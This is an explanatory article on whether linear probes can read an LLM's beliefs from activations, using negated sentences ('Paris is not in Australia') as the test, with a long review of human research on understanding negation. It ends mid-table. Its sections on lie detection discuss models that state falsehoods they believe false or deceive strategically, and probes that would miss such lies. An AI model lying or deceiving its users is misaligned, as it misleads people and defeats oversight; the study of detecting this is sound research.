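# Negation as a Test of Truth Probes, Model Beliefs and Lie Detection

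## What is a negated claim, and why is it a hard test for reading a model's beliefs?

A negated claim is a sentence that denies something, usually with the word "not", as in "Paris is not in Australia". Negated claims have become a standard test in research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2022, several research groups have trained small classifiers on the numbers a model computes while processing a sentence, to try to learn whether the model takes the sentence to be true. A reliable method would let people catch a model that writes one thing and believes another. Negated claims are hard for these classifiers because "not" reverses the truth of a sentence and changes very little else about it.

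### One fact in four versions

Take the fact that Paris is in France, and a wrong country, Australia. Together they yield four sentences.

| Sentence | Polarity | True? | Do the two place names usually go together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | affirmative | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia. | affirmative | no | no |
| Paris is not in Australia. | negated | yes | no |
| Paris is not in France. | negated | no | yes |

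Polarity is whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. The core claim is the sentence without the "not", so the core claim of "Paris is not in Australia" is "Paris is in Australia". A test set has a four-cell design if it includes all four versions of each fact: true affirmative, false affirmative, true negated and false negated.

In the affirmative sentences, the words are associated with each other exactly when the sentence is true. A classifier that has learned only that words like "Paris" and "France" belong together will therefore score perfectly on these sentences, however many we test, but it will get every negated sentence wrong.

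Suppose t is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, c is +1 if the core claim holds and −1 if it does not, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Then t = c × p. If every sentence is affirmative, t = c. When all of them are negated, t = −c, and a classifier can still pass by labelling a sentence true when the names in it don't belong together. A dataset needs both polarities to bring the correlation between t and c to zero, and having equal numbers of sentences for each combination of c and p achieves this.

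The design separates the truth of the whole sentence from the truth of the core claim, but it does not separate a correct core claim from a familiar pairing of words. For example, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" pairs familiar words but is false. A classifier that fails on negated sentences may be tracking geography well but ignoring the "not", or it may be tracking only word association.

Much of the later work reuses two sets of sentences that Marks and Tegmark (2023) built for this purpose in *The Geometry of Truth*. The first, *cities*, uses the template "The city of [city] is in [country]". They took cities of more than 500,000 people from a public database and dropped city-states and any city that shared its name with another on the list. Each city got one true sentence and one false one. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true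 sentences, so that a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. The second set, *neg_cities*, has the same sentences with "not" inserted. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used 748 matched pairs from each set, with sentences such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" from *cities* and "The city of Bokaro is not in China" from *neg_cities*.

To compare truth with association, Marks and Tegmark also correlated whether each sentence is true with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B, a model from Meta, assigns to its text. The correlation was 0.85 on *cities* but −0.63 on *neg_cities*, where false sentences tended to be more probable. For sentences about the meaning of Spanish words, it was 0.95, and −0.89 when they were negated. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model rates France as the most probable country. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, but association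 still affects newer models. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent models repeated the affirmative answer to a negated question in 37–71% of cases.

### Forms of negation

English can express negation in many places. "Not" and "n't" attach to the verb, "never" is a negative adverb, "nobody" is a negative pronoun, and prefixes such as "un-" negate an adjective. Phrases like "it is false that" or "it is not the case that" come before the whole sentence they deny. Logicians favour this outer position, though natural languages almost never use it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Negation* (2015).

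These forms do not all affect a sentence's truth value in the same way. "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates isn't wise" are contradictories, meaning that exactly one of them is true. "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates is unwise" are contraries, meaning that they cannot both be true but can both be false, as they would be if Socrates were moderately wise. Likewise, a person can be neither happy nor unhappy, so adding "un-" to a false sentence does not always make it true. Even a plain "not" can be read as a contrary, since most people take "I don't like him" to mean "I dislike him". "Everybody didn't leave" is ambiguous, because it can mean that nobody left or only that some people stayed.

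The wording of a sentence also doesn't always show whether its claim is affirmative or negative. The logician Gottlob Frege listed sentences such as "Christ is immortal", "Christ is mortal" and "Christ is not immortal", and asked which of the thoughts were affirmative and which were negative. The last two make the same claim, though only one contains "not".

Sentences that say which country a city is in avoid these difficulties, because a city is either in a given country or not. This makes them good for testing, but a result about "not" in such sentences may not hold for "never", for "unhappy", or for a denial spread over a paragraph.

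### What a language model computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the list at every token, using only that token and the ones before it. An activation is the list, or vector, at one token and one layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token into a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

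Information flows only forward through the text, so it matters which token's activation a researcher reads. In "The city of Paris is not in Australia.", the activation at "Paris" cannot reflect the "not", which comes later. An activation can reflect the whole claim only from "Australia" onwards. Most researchers therefore use the activation at the closing full stop. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, used the activation at the token just before it, after an initial check showed little difference.

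Marks and Tegmark tested the choice of token by experiment. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a few labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", then repeated the prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They saved the activations from the Toronto prompt and swapped them into the Chicago run, one token and layer at a time, recording how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Swaps at the city name and at the very end of the prompt, where the answer forms, moved it as expected. Swaps at the end of the statement, on its last word and full stop, also moved it, so Marks and Tegmark looked for a representation of truth there.

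Developers build these models in two phases. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues, followed by stages that optimise its answers for human or AI preferences. Experiments on negation use both kinds of model. A wrong answer is harder to interpret from a base model than from an assistant, because the base model may just be bad at answering questions.

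### Linear probes and how to score them

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, here truth, from activations by a weighted sum. To train one, a researcher collects statements whose truth is known, runs each through the model, and saves the activation at the chosen token and layer. These vectors are the probe's only input; it has no access to the text. Poulis and colleagues write the probe as

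p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training statements, and w holds one weight for each of the activation's 4,096 numbers. The function σ squeezes the weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w until true statements come out near 1 and false ones near 0. The vector w defines a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark also computed w without a training loop, by subtracting the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones.

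Researchers then test the probe on statements that were not in its training data. If it labels them correctly, the activations contain information from which a weighted sum can recover the labels. This does not show that the model uses that information, or that the probe detects truth rather than something that correlated with truth in the training sentences.

The usual metric is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. Three true and three false statements make only nine such pairs, so the AUROC for a set of made-up scores can be calculated by hand.

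| Probe | Scores of true statements | Scores of false statements | Pairs in the right order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 9 of 9 | 1 |
| Good | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 8 of 9 | 0.89 |
| Useless | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 4.5 of 9 | 0.5 |
| Perfectly inverted | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0 of 9 | 0 |

The good probe ranks one pair wrongly, scoring a false statement at 0.6 and a true one at 0.4. The inverted probe ranks every pair wrongly, but reversing the sign of its weights would make every ranking correct. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe's scores track something closely tied to truth, but in the wrong direction. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on affirmative sentences can be inverted in this way on negated ones in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

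Pooling affirmative and negated sentences can hide such an inversion. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to any sentence that pairs Paris with France and 0.1 to any that pairs it with Australia. Its AUROC is 1 on the two affirmative sentences and 0 on the two negated ones, but 0.5 on all four together, the same as random guessing. A score for a mixed test set is therefore hard to interpret without separate scores for each polarity.

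### False statements, honest errors and lies

A statement is false when the world is not as it describes, whatever the speaker thinks. An honest error is a false statement that the speaker believes. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to mislead. This is close to the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), under which a lie need not be false. In the entry's example, from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner is asked where his comrade is and names the cemetery, believing his comrade is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner has lied even though what he said is true.

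Philosophers disagree about whether lying requires an intent to deceive, and Marsili reviews the dispute in *Lying and Insincerity*. Work on AI often leaves intent out. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) say an AI lies if "it states something it believes to be false", and they tie belief to what the model consistently says as a default assistant. A model playing a flat-earther therefore counts as lying about the shape of the Earth, even though it is doing what the user asked. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) include intent. They focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring something about, and distinguish it from being wrong and from saying known falsehoods with no intent to deceive.

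Whichever definition of lying we use, calling a model's statement a lie implies a claim about what the model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model that developers have trained to claim that the sky is green. The model may still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. It may have come to believe that the sky is green. Or it may have learned to produce the words by reflex, with no belief behind them. The output is identical in all three cases, so nobody could tell from the output alone whether a lie detector that fires on it is right.

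The obvious way to find out what a model believes is to ask it. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, researchers ask the model a question in a neutral setting, repeat it three times, and add two questions about related details. They count a belief as firmly held only if all the answers agree, and they do not count the model as having lied if it has no consistent belief. This filters out much of the guessing but works less well against a model that misleads consistently. Levinstein and Herrmann object to self-report more generally, because a model asked for its beliefs probably does not look up an inner record and only has to produce an answer that fits its training.

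Probes are appealing because they bypass the model's answers, but they have to have learned to track truth itself. Von Klinski and colleagues found that many existing probes instead track features that only correlate with truth in their training data, such as how likely a response is or whether it complies with an instruction. A probe that tracks the core claim and ignores the negation makes the same kind of mistake. If a model that knows where Paris is tells someone "Paris is not in France", this probe classifies the lie as honest. It also flags the honest statement "Paris is not in Australia" as false.

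## How do people understand and remember a sentence with "not" in it?

People usually understand negated sentences correctly, but they take longer and make more mistakes than with affirmative ones. Psychologists have measured this since the late 1950s, and they disagree mostly about the order in which people process the parts of the sentence. Some think that a reader of "Paris is not in Australia" first represents the core claim, that Paris is in Australia, and then revises it to include the "not". Others think the reader can represent the negated meaning directly. The order may also matter for memory, because a person who stores the core claim with a separate "not" can later forget the "not" and believe the reverse of what they read.

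### Checking a sentence against a picture

The classic model comes from Clark and Chase (1972), in *On the Process of Comparing Sentences against Pictures*. They showed people a star and a plus, one above the other, with a sentence such as "Star isn't above plus", and timed how long they took to judge the sentence true or false. In their model, people convert the sentence and the picture into the same abstract format and then compare them. A picture with the star on top becomes above[star, plus], and the example sentence becomes not[above[star, plus]].

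1. Set a truth index to "true".
2. Compare the inner parts, which give the order of the two shapes. If they differ, flip the index.
3. Compare the outer parts, which show whether there is a "not". The picture's code never contains one, so a negated sentence always flips the index here.
4. Answer with the value that the index now has.

This procedure computes t = c × p from the previous section, with each flip as a multiplication by −1. Each flip also takes time. For a picture with the star above the plus, the model gives these results:

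| Sentence | Type | Flips | Answer | Fitted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star is above plus. | true affirmative | 0 | true | 1,763 ms |
| Plus is above star. | false affirmative | 1 | false | 1,950 ms |
| Star isn't above plus. | false negated | 1 | false | 2,448 ms |
| Plus isn't above star. | true negated | 2 | true | 2,635 ms |

Each time is a sum of values that Clark and Chase fitted to their first experiment. Reading the sentence, looking at the picture and pressing the button took 1,763 milliseconds. A mismatch between the inner parts added 187 ms. Negation added 685 ms, which includes the extra time to encode "isn't" and the time for the flip it causes.

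True negated sentences take the longest to judge in this model because they need two flips. *Exploring Modality Switching Effects in Negated Sentences* (Hald, Hocking and colleagues, 2013) explains that the same order often appears when people judge sentences from general knowledge. People confirm "Six is an even number" faster than they reject "Six is an odd number". Negation reverses this advantage for true sentences, so people reject "Six is not an even number" faster than they confirm "Six is not an odd number".

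Not everyone processes negation this way. MacLeod, Hunt and Mathews (1978), in *Individual Differences in the Verification of Sentence-Picture Relationships*, let 70 students read each sentence for as long as they liked, then showed the picture half a second after they finished. Measured from the picture's appearance, true affirmatives took 773 ms on average and false affirmatives 972 ms. But true negated sentences took 1,172 ms, slightly less than the 1,195 ms for false negated ones. These averages combined two strategies. Most students' response times fitted Carpenter and Just's later version of the model, in which the comparison starts again after every mismatch. A smaller group seemed to turn the sentence into an image of the expected picture, and these students scored much higher on a test of spatial ability. Someone who reads "Plus is not above star" and imagines the star on top has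 dealt with the negation before the picture appears. Tversky (1975) had already argued that people who must wait for the picture can save memory by storing an image instead of the words.

These response times may not measure comprehension. Tanenhaus, Carroll and Bever (1976), in *Sentence-picture verification models as theories of sentence comprehension*, objected that such models describe, at best, how people verify sentences they have already understood. If so, the extra flip would be part of judging the sentence and would be little evidence of how people read it. But an experiment by Kaup and colleagues suggests that judging can't be the whole explanation. People only had to indicate whether a preceding sentence had mentioned the two objects in a picture, not whether the sentence was true, and they still responded faster after false negated sentences than after true ones.

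### A brain response that ignored the "not"

Electrodes on the scalp can record the brain's response while a person is still reading. About 250 ms after a word appears, the voltage starts to become more negative, and this change peaks at around 400 ms. Researchers call this response the N400. It is larger for words that are unexpected or fit badly with what came before, such as "socks" at the end of "He spread the warm bread with socks".

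Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983), in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, used a brain response called the N400 to study when negation takes effect. People read short sentences in pieces, such as "A sparrow / is not / a vehicle", and judged whether each was true. In affirmative sentences, "vehicle" produced a larger N400 than "bird". The same happened in negated sentences, even though "vehicle" makes those true and "bird" makes them false. The size of the N400 therefore depended on whether the core claim was true, regardless of the "not". Fischler and colleagues concluded that readers deal with a negative only after they have understood the proposition it denies. Ettinger later used the same sentences to test language models.

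Their result could also reflect word association. "Sparrow" is associated with "bird" but not with "vehicle", so the four-cell design can't distinguish a brain response to the word pair from a response to the core claim. A response to the word pair could occur even if the reader had not yet put any claim together. Rück, Dudschig and colleagues (2021) raise this problem in *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks*, for the 1983 study and for a later one with sentences such as "Zebras are not stripy".

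### Two steps, and the time between them

The psychologist Barbara Kaup and her colleagues built a general account of understanding on the idea that people process a negated sentence's core claim first. In this two-step account, a reader of "The door is not open" first imagines an open door and then replaces it with a closed one. The replacement takes time, so readers tested soon after the sentence should show traces of the open door, and readers tested later should show traces of the closed one.

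In 2006, Kaup, Lüdtke and Zwaan asked people to name an object in a picture shortly after reading a sentence about it. After negated sentences, people named the object faster if the picture showed its actual state, but only when the picture came 1,500 ms later, not 750 ms. After affirmative sentences, this advantage was already there at 750 ms.

Brain recordings showed a similar timetable. Lüdtke, Friedrich and colleagues (2008), in *Event-related potential correlates of negation in a sentence-picture verification paradigm*, showed people sentences such as "In the front of the tower there is a ghost", or the same sentence with "no ghost", and then a matching or mismatching picture. When the picture came 250 ms after the sentence, the N400 to the picture depended on whether the sentence had mentioned the object, regardless of whether it had affirmed or denied it. When the delay was 1,500 ms,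 the N400 still depended on whether the object had been mentioned, but it also reflected negation and whether the sentence was true of the picture.

Dudschig and Kaup showed the switch more directly with two-word instructions. People pressed a left or right key in response to "now left", "not left", "now right" or "not right", while the researchers recorded the brain activity that prepares a hand to move. After "not left", the brain first prepared the left hand and then the right. Beltrán, Morera and colleagues (2019), in *Brain Inhibitory Mechanisms Are Involved in the Processing of Sentential Negation*, count this as clear support for two steps. This result is harder to explain by word association than the sparrow result, because the brain prepared an action that the instruction had ruled out. But unlike in most reading, the instructions had no context and people had to respond quickly.

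Results for the early stage are less consistent across experiments than we would expect from the account. Kaup and Zwaan gave people short texts containing sentences such as "Sam was relieved that Laura was not wearing her pink dress", and asked whether the word "pink" had occurred. At 500 ms, people were already slower if the text had negated the colour. At 1,500 ms, their speed depended on whether the situation contained anything pink, as it does if Sam "wished" that Laura was not wearing the dress, because Laura is then wearing it. In other experiments that Beltrán and colleagues review, an early test found no difference between affirmative and negated sentences, and the slowing appeared only later. So the "not" can have some effect within half a second, but readers may need longer to work out what situation the text describes.

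When listeners have enough time before the last word, their brain responses can depend on whether the sentence is true. Herbert and Kübler (2011), in *Dogs Cannot Bark*, played German sentences to 18 people, with a pause of 1.5 seconds between the negation and the word that made the sentence true or false. From 600 to 1,000 ms after that word, the responses were larger for false sentences such as "Dogs cannot bark" than for true ones such as "Dogs cannot fly". If the responses depended only on word association, they would have been larger for "Dogs cannot fly", because dogs are less associated with flying than with barking. The long pause makes it hard to tell how quickly negation would take effect in ordinary speech.

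### When the denial has a point

In conversation, people mostly deny things that somebody might believe, so they rarely say that a sparrow is not a vehicle. Peter Wason suggested in 1965 that negated sentences are easier to understand when they deny something plausible. He showed people eight circles, seven of one colour and one of another. If only circle 4 was blue and the rest were red, "Circle 4 is not red" corrected a reasonable expectation, and people handled such sentences more easily than ones such as "Circle 5 is not blue".

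Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, tested this idea by measuring the N400. They wrote true and false sentences, with and without negation, and asked people to rate how natural the true negated ones were. "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous" sounds natural because many people suppose that diving is dangerous. "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous" is true but sounds odd. A separate group read the sentences for comprehension, without being asked to judge their truth, while Nieuwland and Kuperberg recorded the N400 to the critical word.

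In the natural negated sentences, false words produced a larger N400 than true ones, just as in affirmative sentences. Readers of the scuba sentence had evidently processed "isn't" by the time they reached "dangerous". Otherwise, the N400 would have been larger for the word that makes the sentence true. In the odd sentences, true and false words produced N400s of similar size. These results are hard to reconcile with a version of the two-step account in which every reader must process the core claim before the negation can have any effect.

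Context may also explain why readers in so many laboratory experiments think of the core claim early on. An isolated sentence such as "Mike didn't iron his shirt" makes readers wonder why anyone would mention it. The most likely reason is that somebody thought he had, so readers may think of an ironed shirt to work out what the writer is responding to. Tian, Breheny and Ferguson tested this in 2010 by rewording such sentences. In "It was Mike who didn't iron his shirt", the writer takes it for granted that someone didn't iron his shirt and identifies him as Mike. After sentences of this form, people responded faster to pictures of the actual state (an unironed shirt), even when the pictures came soon afterwards, whereas after plain negated sentences they responded faster to pictures of the core claim (an ironed shirt).

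Even an informative negation does not always affect the N400, though. The University of Delaware's *Informative Use of Negation* describes an experiment in which people guessed the meanings of invented words. If someone has guessed that a "crilge" is a fish, the sentence "A crilge is not a fish" corrects that guess, but the N400 was still insensitive to the negation.

Rück and colleagues see a broader problem with the N400 evidence. Some researchers assume that readers take in negation at once and test whether the N400 reflects it, while others assume that the N400 would reflect any negation readers had taken in and use it to test whether they have. When "not" doesn't change the N400, the reader may have missed the negation, or the N400 may not measure that part of understanding. A null result alone can't show which explanation is right, so the scuba result is more informative than the crilge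 one.

### Is the difficulty only a lack of predictability?

A context that makes a denial natural usually also makes its last word easier to guess. Perhaps true negated sentences are hard only because they can end in so many ways. "A sparrow is a" leads naturally to "bird", while "A sparrow is not a" could end in "vehicle", "hammer" or almost anything else. Nieuwland later tested this by varying how predictable the last words were. When they were easy to predict, truth had the same effect on the N400 in affirmative and negated sentences. True negated sentences showed their usual disadvantage only when the last words were hard to predict.

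Rück and colleagues tested the idea by measuring response times, with materials designed to rule out word association. Their sentences described coloured and patterned shapes, on the assumption that people associate blue no more with a circle than with a square. In some displays the shapes differed in one property, such as a blue circle beside a red square. There, "The square is not" has an obvious ending, "blue". In other displays the shapes differed in two properties, such as colour and size, so the ending was harder to guess. They recruited 82 people for a pretest, in which readers completed true negated sentences with the expected word 84% of the time in the predictable displays, compared with 9% and 33% in the two kinds of less predictable display.

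The main experiment used 120 combinations of picture and sentence and kept data from 40 people. They took longer over negated sentences. With affirmative sentences, they confirmed true ones faster than they rejected false ones, but this difference disappeared with negation. It disappeared most clearly in the predictable displays, where it should have returned if unpredictability were the cause. People also made more errors on true negated sentences than on false negated ones at every level of predictability.

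Word association can't explain this pattern either, because the shapes and colours had no lasting association. Rück and colleagues suggest that the difficulty may have different sources in different experiments. When people have to decide whether a sentence is true, the decision may be the slow part, as in Clark and Chase's model. The N400 arises earlier and may respond to association or predictability. This would reconcile their findings with Nieuwland's, but it doesn't explain why Kaup's group found the same pattern in response times when people made no judgement of truth.

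### Eyes, hands and spoken sentences

When people hear about a thing, they tend to look towards the place where they saw it, even if it is no longer there. If listeners always imagined the core claim first, their eyes might therefore go briefly to where they had seen a picture of it. Vanek, Matić Škorić and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mental simulation of the factual and the illusory in negation processing*, with 42 speakers of English and 42 speakers of Croatian. Each trial showed two pictures side by side for 2.5 seconds, such as a whole coconut and a broken one. The screen then went blank and the listener heard a sentence such as "The monkey didn't break the coconut". Afterwards the pictures came back and the listener chose the one that fitted.

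While the screen was blank, listeners looked more at the place of the picture that fitted the sentence.

| Language and sentence | Looks to the picture that fits | Looks to the other picture | Delay before a preference appeared, compared with affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, affirmative | 61% | 40% | – |
| English, "didn't" | 57% | 43% | 564 ms |
| English, "nobody" | 58% | 43% | 552 ms |
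| Croatian, affirmative | 63% | 42% | – |
| Croatian, "not" | 57% | 44% | 1,772 ms |
| Croatian, "nobody" | 58% | 48% | 1,396 ms |

The study included "nobody" because Croatian requires a second negative there. "Nobody broke the coconut" is literally "Nobody didn't break the coconut", and Vanek and colleagues expected the extra cue to help. It made no reliable difference to the timing. (In English, the delay for "nobody" just missed statistical significance.)

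Vanek and colleagues interpret the looks as evidence for a direct route, because listeners showed no early preference for the broken coconut. This is good evidence against a long first step that affects where people look, but a short one could have gone undetected. The preference for the correct picture came more than half a second later with negation than without it, and some processing must have taken up that time. The design also makes a direct route easier than usual, because with only two pictures, "didn't break" identifies the whole coconut. Each pair appeared three times, twice with a negated sentence, so listeners could also have learned what to expect. Vanek and colleagues think this unlikely, because no preference had formed by the end of the preview.

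Measurements of grip force support the same conclusion. In a study that Beltrán and colleagues describe, people held a force sensor while listening to sentences such as "At the gym, Fiona lifts the dumbbells". For the first 200 ms after the verb, their grip was the same whether the sentence was affirmative or negated. It then tightened steadily for "lifts" and stayed at its resting level for "doesn't lift". If listeners had first simulated the lifting when they heard "doesn't lift", their grip should have tightened and then relaxed. This conflicts with the result for "not left", where the brain first prepared the wrong hand. The tasks may explain the difference, since the people who read "not left" had a left key under their fingers and were waiting to press a key, while the people in the grip study had no response to make.

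Farshchi, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *Brain responses to negated and affirmative meanings in the auditory modality*, used longer sentences, in which the negation came well before the word that did or didn't fit it. Their 32 English speakers heard that a biography was "authorized", "not authorized" or "unauthorized", and therefore that its details were "correct" or "wrong". When the ending fitted, people judged 91% of the affirmative sentences correctly, 84% of those with "not" and 81% of those with "un-". An ending that didn't fit produced an N400 in affirmative sentences, but after "not" it produced only a later response, from 650 to 800 ms.

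In an earlier version, people read the same sentences word by word. If they had skipped the "not" at first, "wrong" should have produced a larger N400 than "correct" after "not authorized". Instead, the two words produced equally large N400s, followed by a later difference consistent with the sentence's meaning. Farshchi and colleagues take this as evidence against a strict two-step process. The result suggests that negation slowed integration, but without a stage at which readers treated "not authorized" as "authorized".

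### Does "not" reverse a meaning or weaken it?

Readers judged "not good" to be milder than "bad" in a 2024 study by Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues, *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*. Both sides in the dispute tend to assume that readers treat the two as equivalent. In the study's first experiment, 78 people read phrases such as "really good" and "not good" and rated the meaning by moving a cursor along a scale, for example from very bad to very good. For negated phrases, the cursor first moved towards the adjective's side of the scale, as if the "not" were absent, then turned towards the opposite side but stopped nearer the middle than it did for the opposite adjective.

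In a second experiment, Zuanazzi and colleagues recorded the brain's magnetic fields in 26 people. They trained a classifier on the recordings for affirmative phrases to tell adjectives at one end of a scale from those at the other, then applied it to negated phrases. The classifier should have scored below chance if "not" turned the representation of "bad" into that of "good", and as well as before if "not" had no effect. Within 600 ms of the adjective, it scored above chance but worse than on affirmative phrases. The brain's representation of "not bad" therefore still resembled that of "bad", but was weaker.

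Readers could show this result even if they fully processed the negation. Good and bad are contraries, so something that is not good may be average, and a weakened "good" is close to what "not good" means. The finding may not hold for claims with only two possible values, such as whether a city is in a country. It also covers the adjective's representation for only a little more than half a second, and the ratings show that people's interpretation kept changing after their first response.

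Suppression could cause this weakening. Beltrán and colleagues tested whether negation uses the brain's system for holding back an action. In their study, 27 Spanish-speaking students read sentences such as "Now you will not cut the bread". A coloured circle appeared 300 ms after the verb, signalling them either to press a key or to refrain. Refraining increases a slow brain rhythm called theta, and the size of this increase differed between negated and affirmative sentences, both for hand actions and for mental events such as wishing. This suggests that negation and holding back an action use some of the same brain mechanisms. They note that suppression is compatible with either theory, because it could remove a core claim that the reader has already represented or prevent the claim from becoming active at all.

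### What people remember of a denial

People who understand a denial may not remember it later as a denial. In *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"* (2004), Mayo, Schul and Burnstein compared two ways of storing a denial in memory. People can store the core claim with a mental tag that marks it as false, but they can later forget the tag. Or they can replace the negated phrase with a single idea that needs no tag, such as "innocent" for "not guilty".

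They expected fusion to depend on whether the negated word has a familiar opposite. "Not tidy" can be replaced with "messy", but "romantic" has no everyday opposite, so readers have nothing to replace "not romantic" with. People read descriptions such as "Tom is not a tidy person" and then judged whether a behaviour fitted. If the trait had a familiar opposite, they were faster to judge behaviour that fitted the negated description, such as Tom losing things. Otherwise, they were faster to judge behaviour that fitted the trait itself, so reading that someone is not romantic brought romantic behaviour to mind. In later memory tests, people were also more likely to forget the "not" in descriptions without a familiar opposite. The coconut experiment may have favoured fusion for the same reason, because readers can think of an unbroken coconut as whole.

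Daniel Gilbert made a stronger claim about why denials fail. He argued that people initially accept a statement as part of understanding it, and that rejecting it is a second step that takes effort. He traced this view to the philosopher Spinoza. The alternative, which he associated with Descartes, is that people understand a statement before deciding whether to believe it. If Gilbert is right, interrupting people before they can reject a statement should leave them believing false ones, but should not make them doubt true ones.

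Gilbert, Krull and Malone tested this in 1990 with invented vocabulary. People read statements such as "A monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials, a tone sounded soon afterwards and they had to press a button. In a later test, they correctly identified 55% of the false statements without an interruption and 35% with one. For true statements, the interruption made almost no difference, with 55% correct without it and 58% with it. People also mistook false statements for true ones more often when they had been interrupted.

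Hasson, Simmons and Todorov replied in 2005, in *Believe It or Not*, that the result might come from the statements used in the experiment. Learning that a monishna is not a star tells a person nothing about what a monishna is, which leaves little to remember except the statement and the label "false". Other statements are informative when false. If it is false that someone owns a television, we learn something unusual about them. When they repeated the experiment with both kinds of statement, interrupting people made them worse at remembering that a statement was false, but only when the false version was uninformative.

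They also tested whether people can understand a claim without believing it. Participants read statements marked as true, marked as false or left unmarked, and then decided whether a string of letters was a word. They recognised a word implied by the statement faster if they believed the statement was true. Statements of unknown truth gave no such advantage. This is difficult to reconcile with Gilbert's view, which implies that people automatically accept these statements too, although recognition speed is only an indirect measure of belief.

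These experiments on belief used labels that came after a complete affirmative statement, so they don't show how people read a "not" inside a sentence. Their results are consistent with Mayo's finding that people remember a denial better when it gives them an affirmative idea of what is true than when they have only the original claim and a tag marking it false.

Researchers broadly agree that people often take longer and make more mistakes when a sentence is negated, especially if it has no context. But researchers no longer have good reason to think a separate first step is always necessary. Even Beltrán and colleagues, who take the two-step account as their default, acknowledge evidence that people sometimes process a negated sentence the same way as an affirmative one. Whether people do depends on what they expected, whether the denied idea has a ready opposite, and how soon they have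 to respond.

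## What do the human findings predict about a language model's internal states?

Psychologists infer what a reader represents from response times, eye movements and brain recordings. With a language model, researchers can read the activations at every layer and check whether they track the core claim, the truth of the whole sentence, or both, so we can turn the accounts of human negation into testable predictions. Most of these predictions concern a probe trained on affirmative sentences and applied to negated ones, so we first work out what such a probe can do.

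### What a probe trained on affirmative sentences will do

As before, truth is t = c × p, where c stands for the core claim, p for polarity, and each is +1 or −1. Suppose the activation at the end of a sentence is a sum of four vectors, plus some scatter from everything else about the sentence:

h = μ + p·b + t·t_G + c·t_P

Here μ is the average activation over all the sentences, and b separates affirmative sentences from negated ones. The equation adds t_G, the general truth direction, when a sentence is true and subtracts it when the sentence is false, whatever the polarity. It adds t_P, the core-match direction, when the core claim without the "not" is true and subtracts it when that claim is false. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, used these two directions to explain why probes trained on affirmative sentences fail on negated ones. Their equation needs no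 b because, according to *Social Priors* (2026), they subtract each dataset's average before fitting, and each dataset has only one polarity.

The equation gives these averages for the four cells:

| Sentence | c | p | t | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 | μ + b + t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Australia. | −1 | +1 | −1 | μ + b − t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in Australia. | −1 | −1 | +1 | μ − b + t_G − t_P |
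| Paris is not in France. | +1 | −1 | −1 | μ − b − t_G + t_P |

The equation has four unknown vectors, so we can always find values that exactly fit the four averages from a four-cell test set. We can therefore use the equation to describe those averages without assuming anything about how the model works. It becomes falsifiable when we claim that the same t_G and t_P will also fit other topics or other forms of negation.

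Subtracting the average for false sentences from the average for true ones gives 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative sentences and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. A mean-difference probe trained on affirmative sentences therefore points along w = t_G + t_P. (Its length doesn't affect how it ranks sentences.) Multiplying w by each difference gives the gap between the average scores of true and false sentences:

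- affirmative: 2|t_G + t_P|²
- negated: 2(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The gap for affirmative sentences is positive unless t_G and t_P cancel out. For negated sentences, the terms containing the angle between the two vectors cancel, so the gap's sign depends only on which vector is longer.

Three made-up cases with two-dimensional vectors show the possible outcomes. The scores leave out μ, b and the scatter.

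| | t_G | t_P | w | True affirmative | False affirmative | True negated | False negated | AUROC on negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
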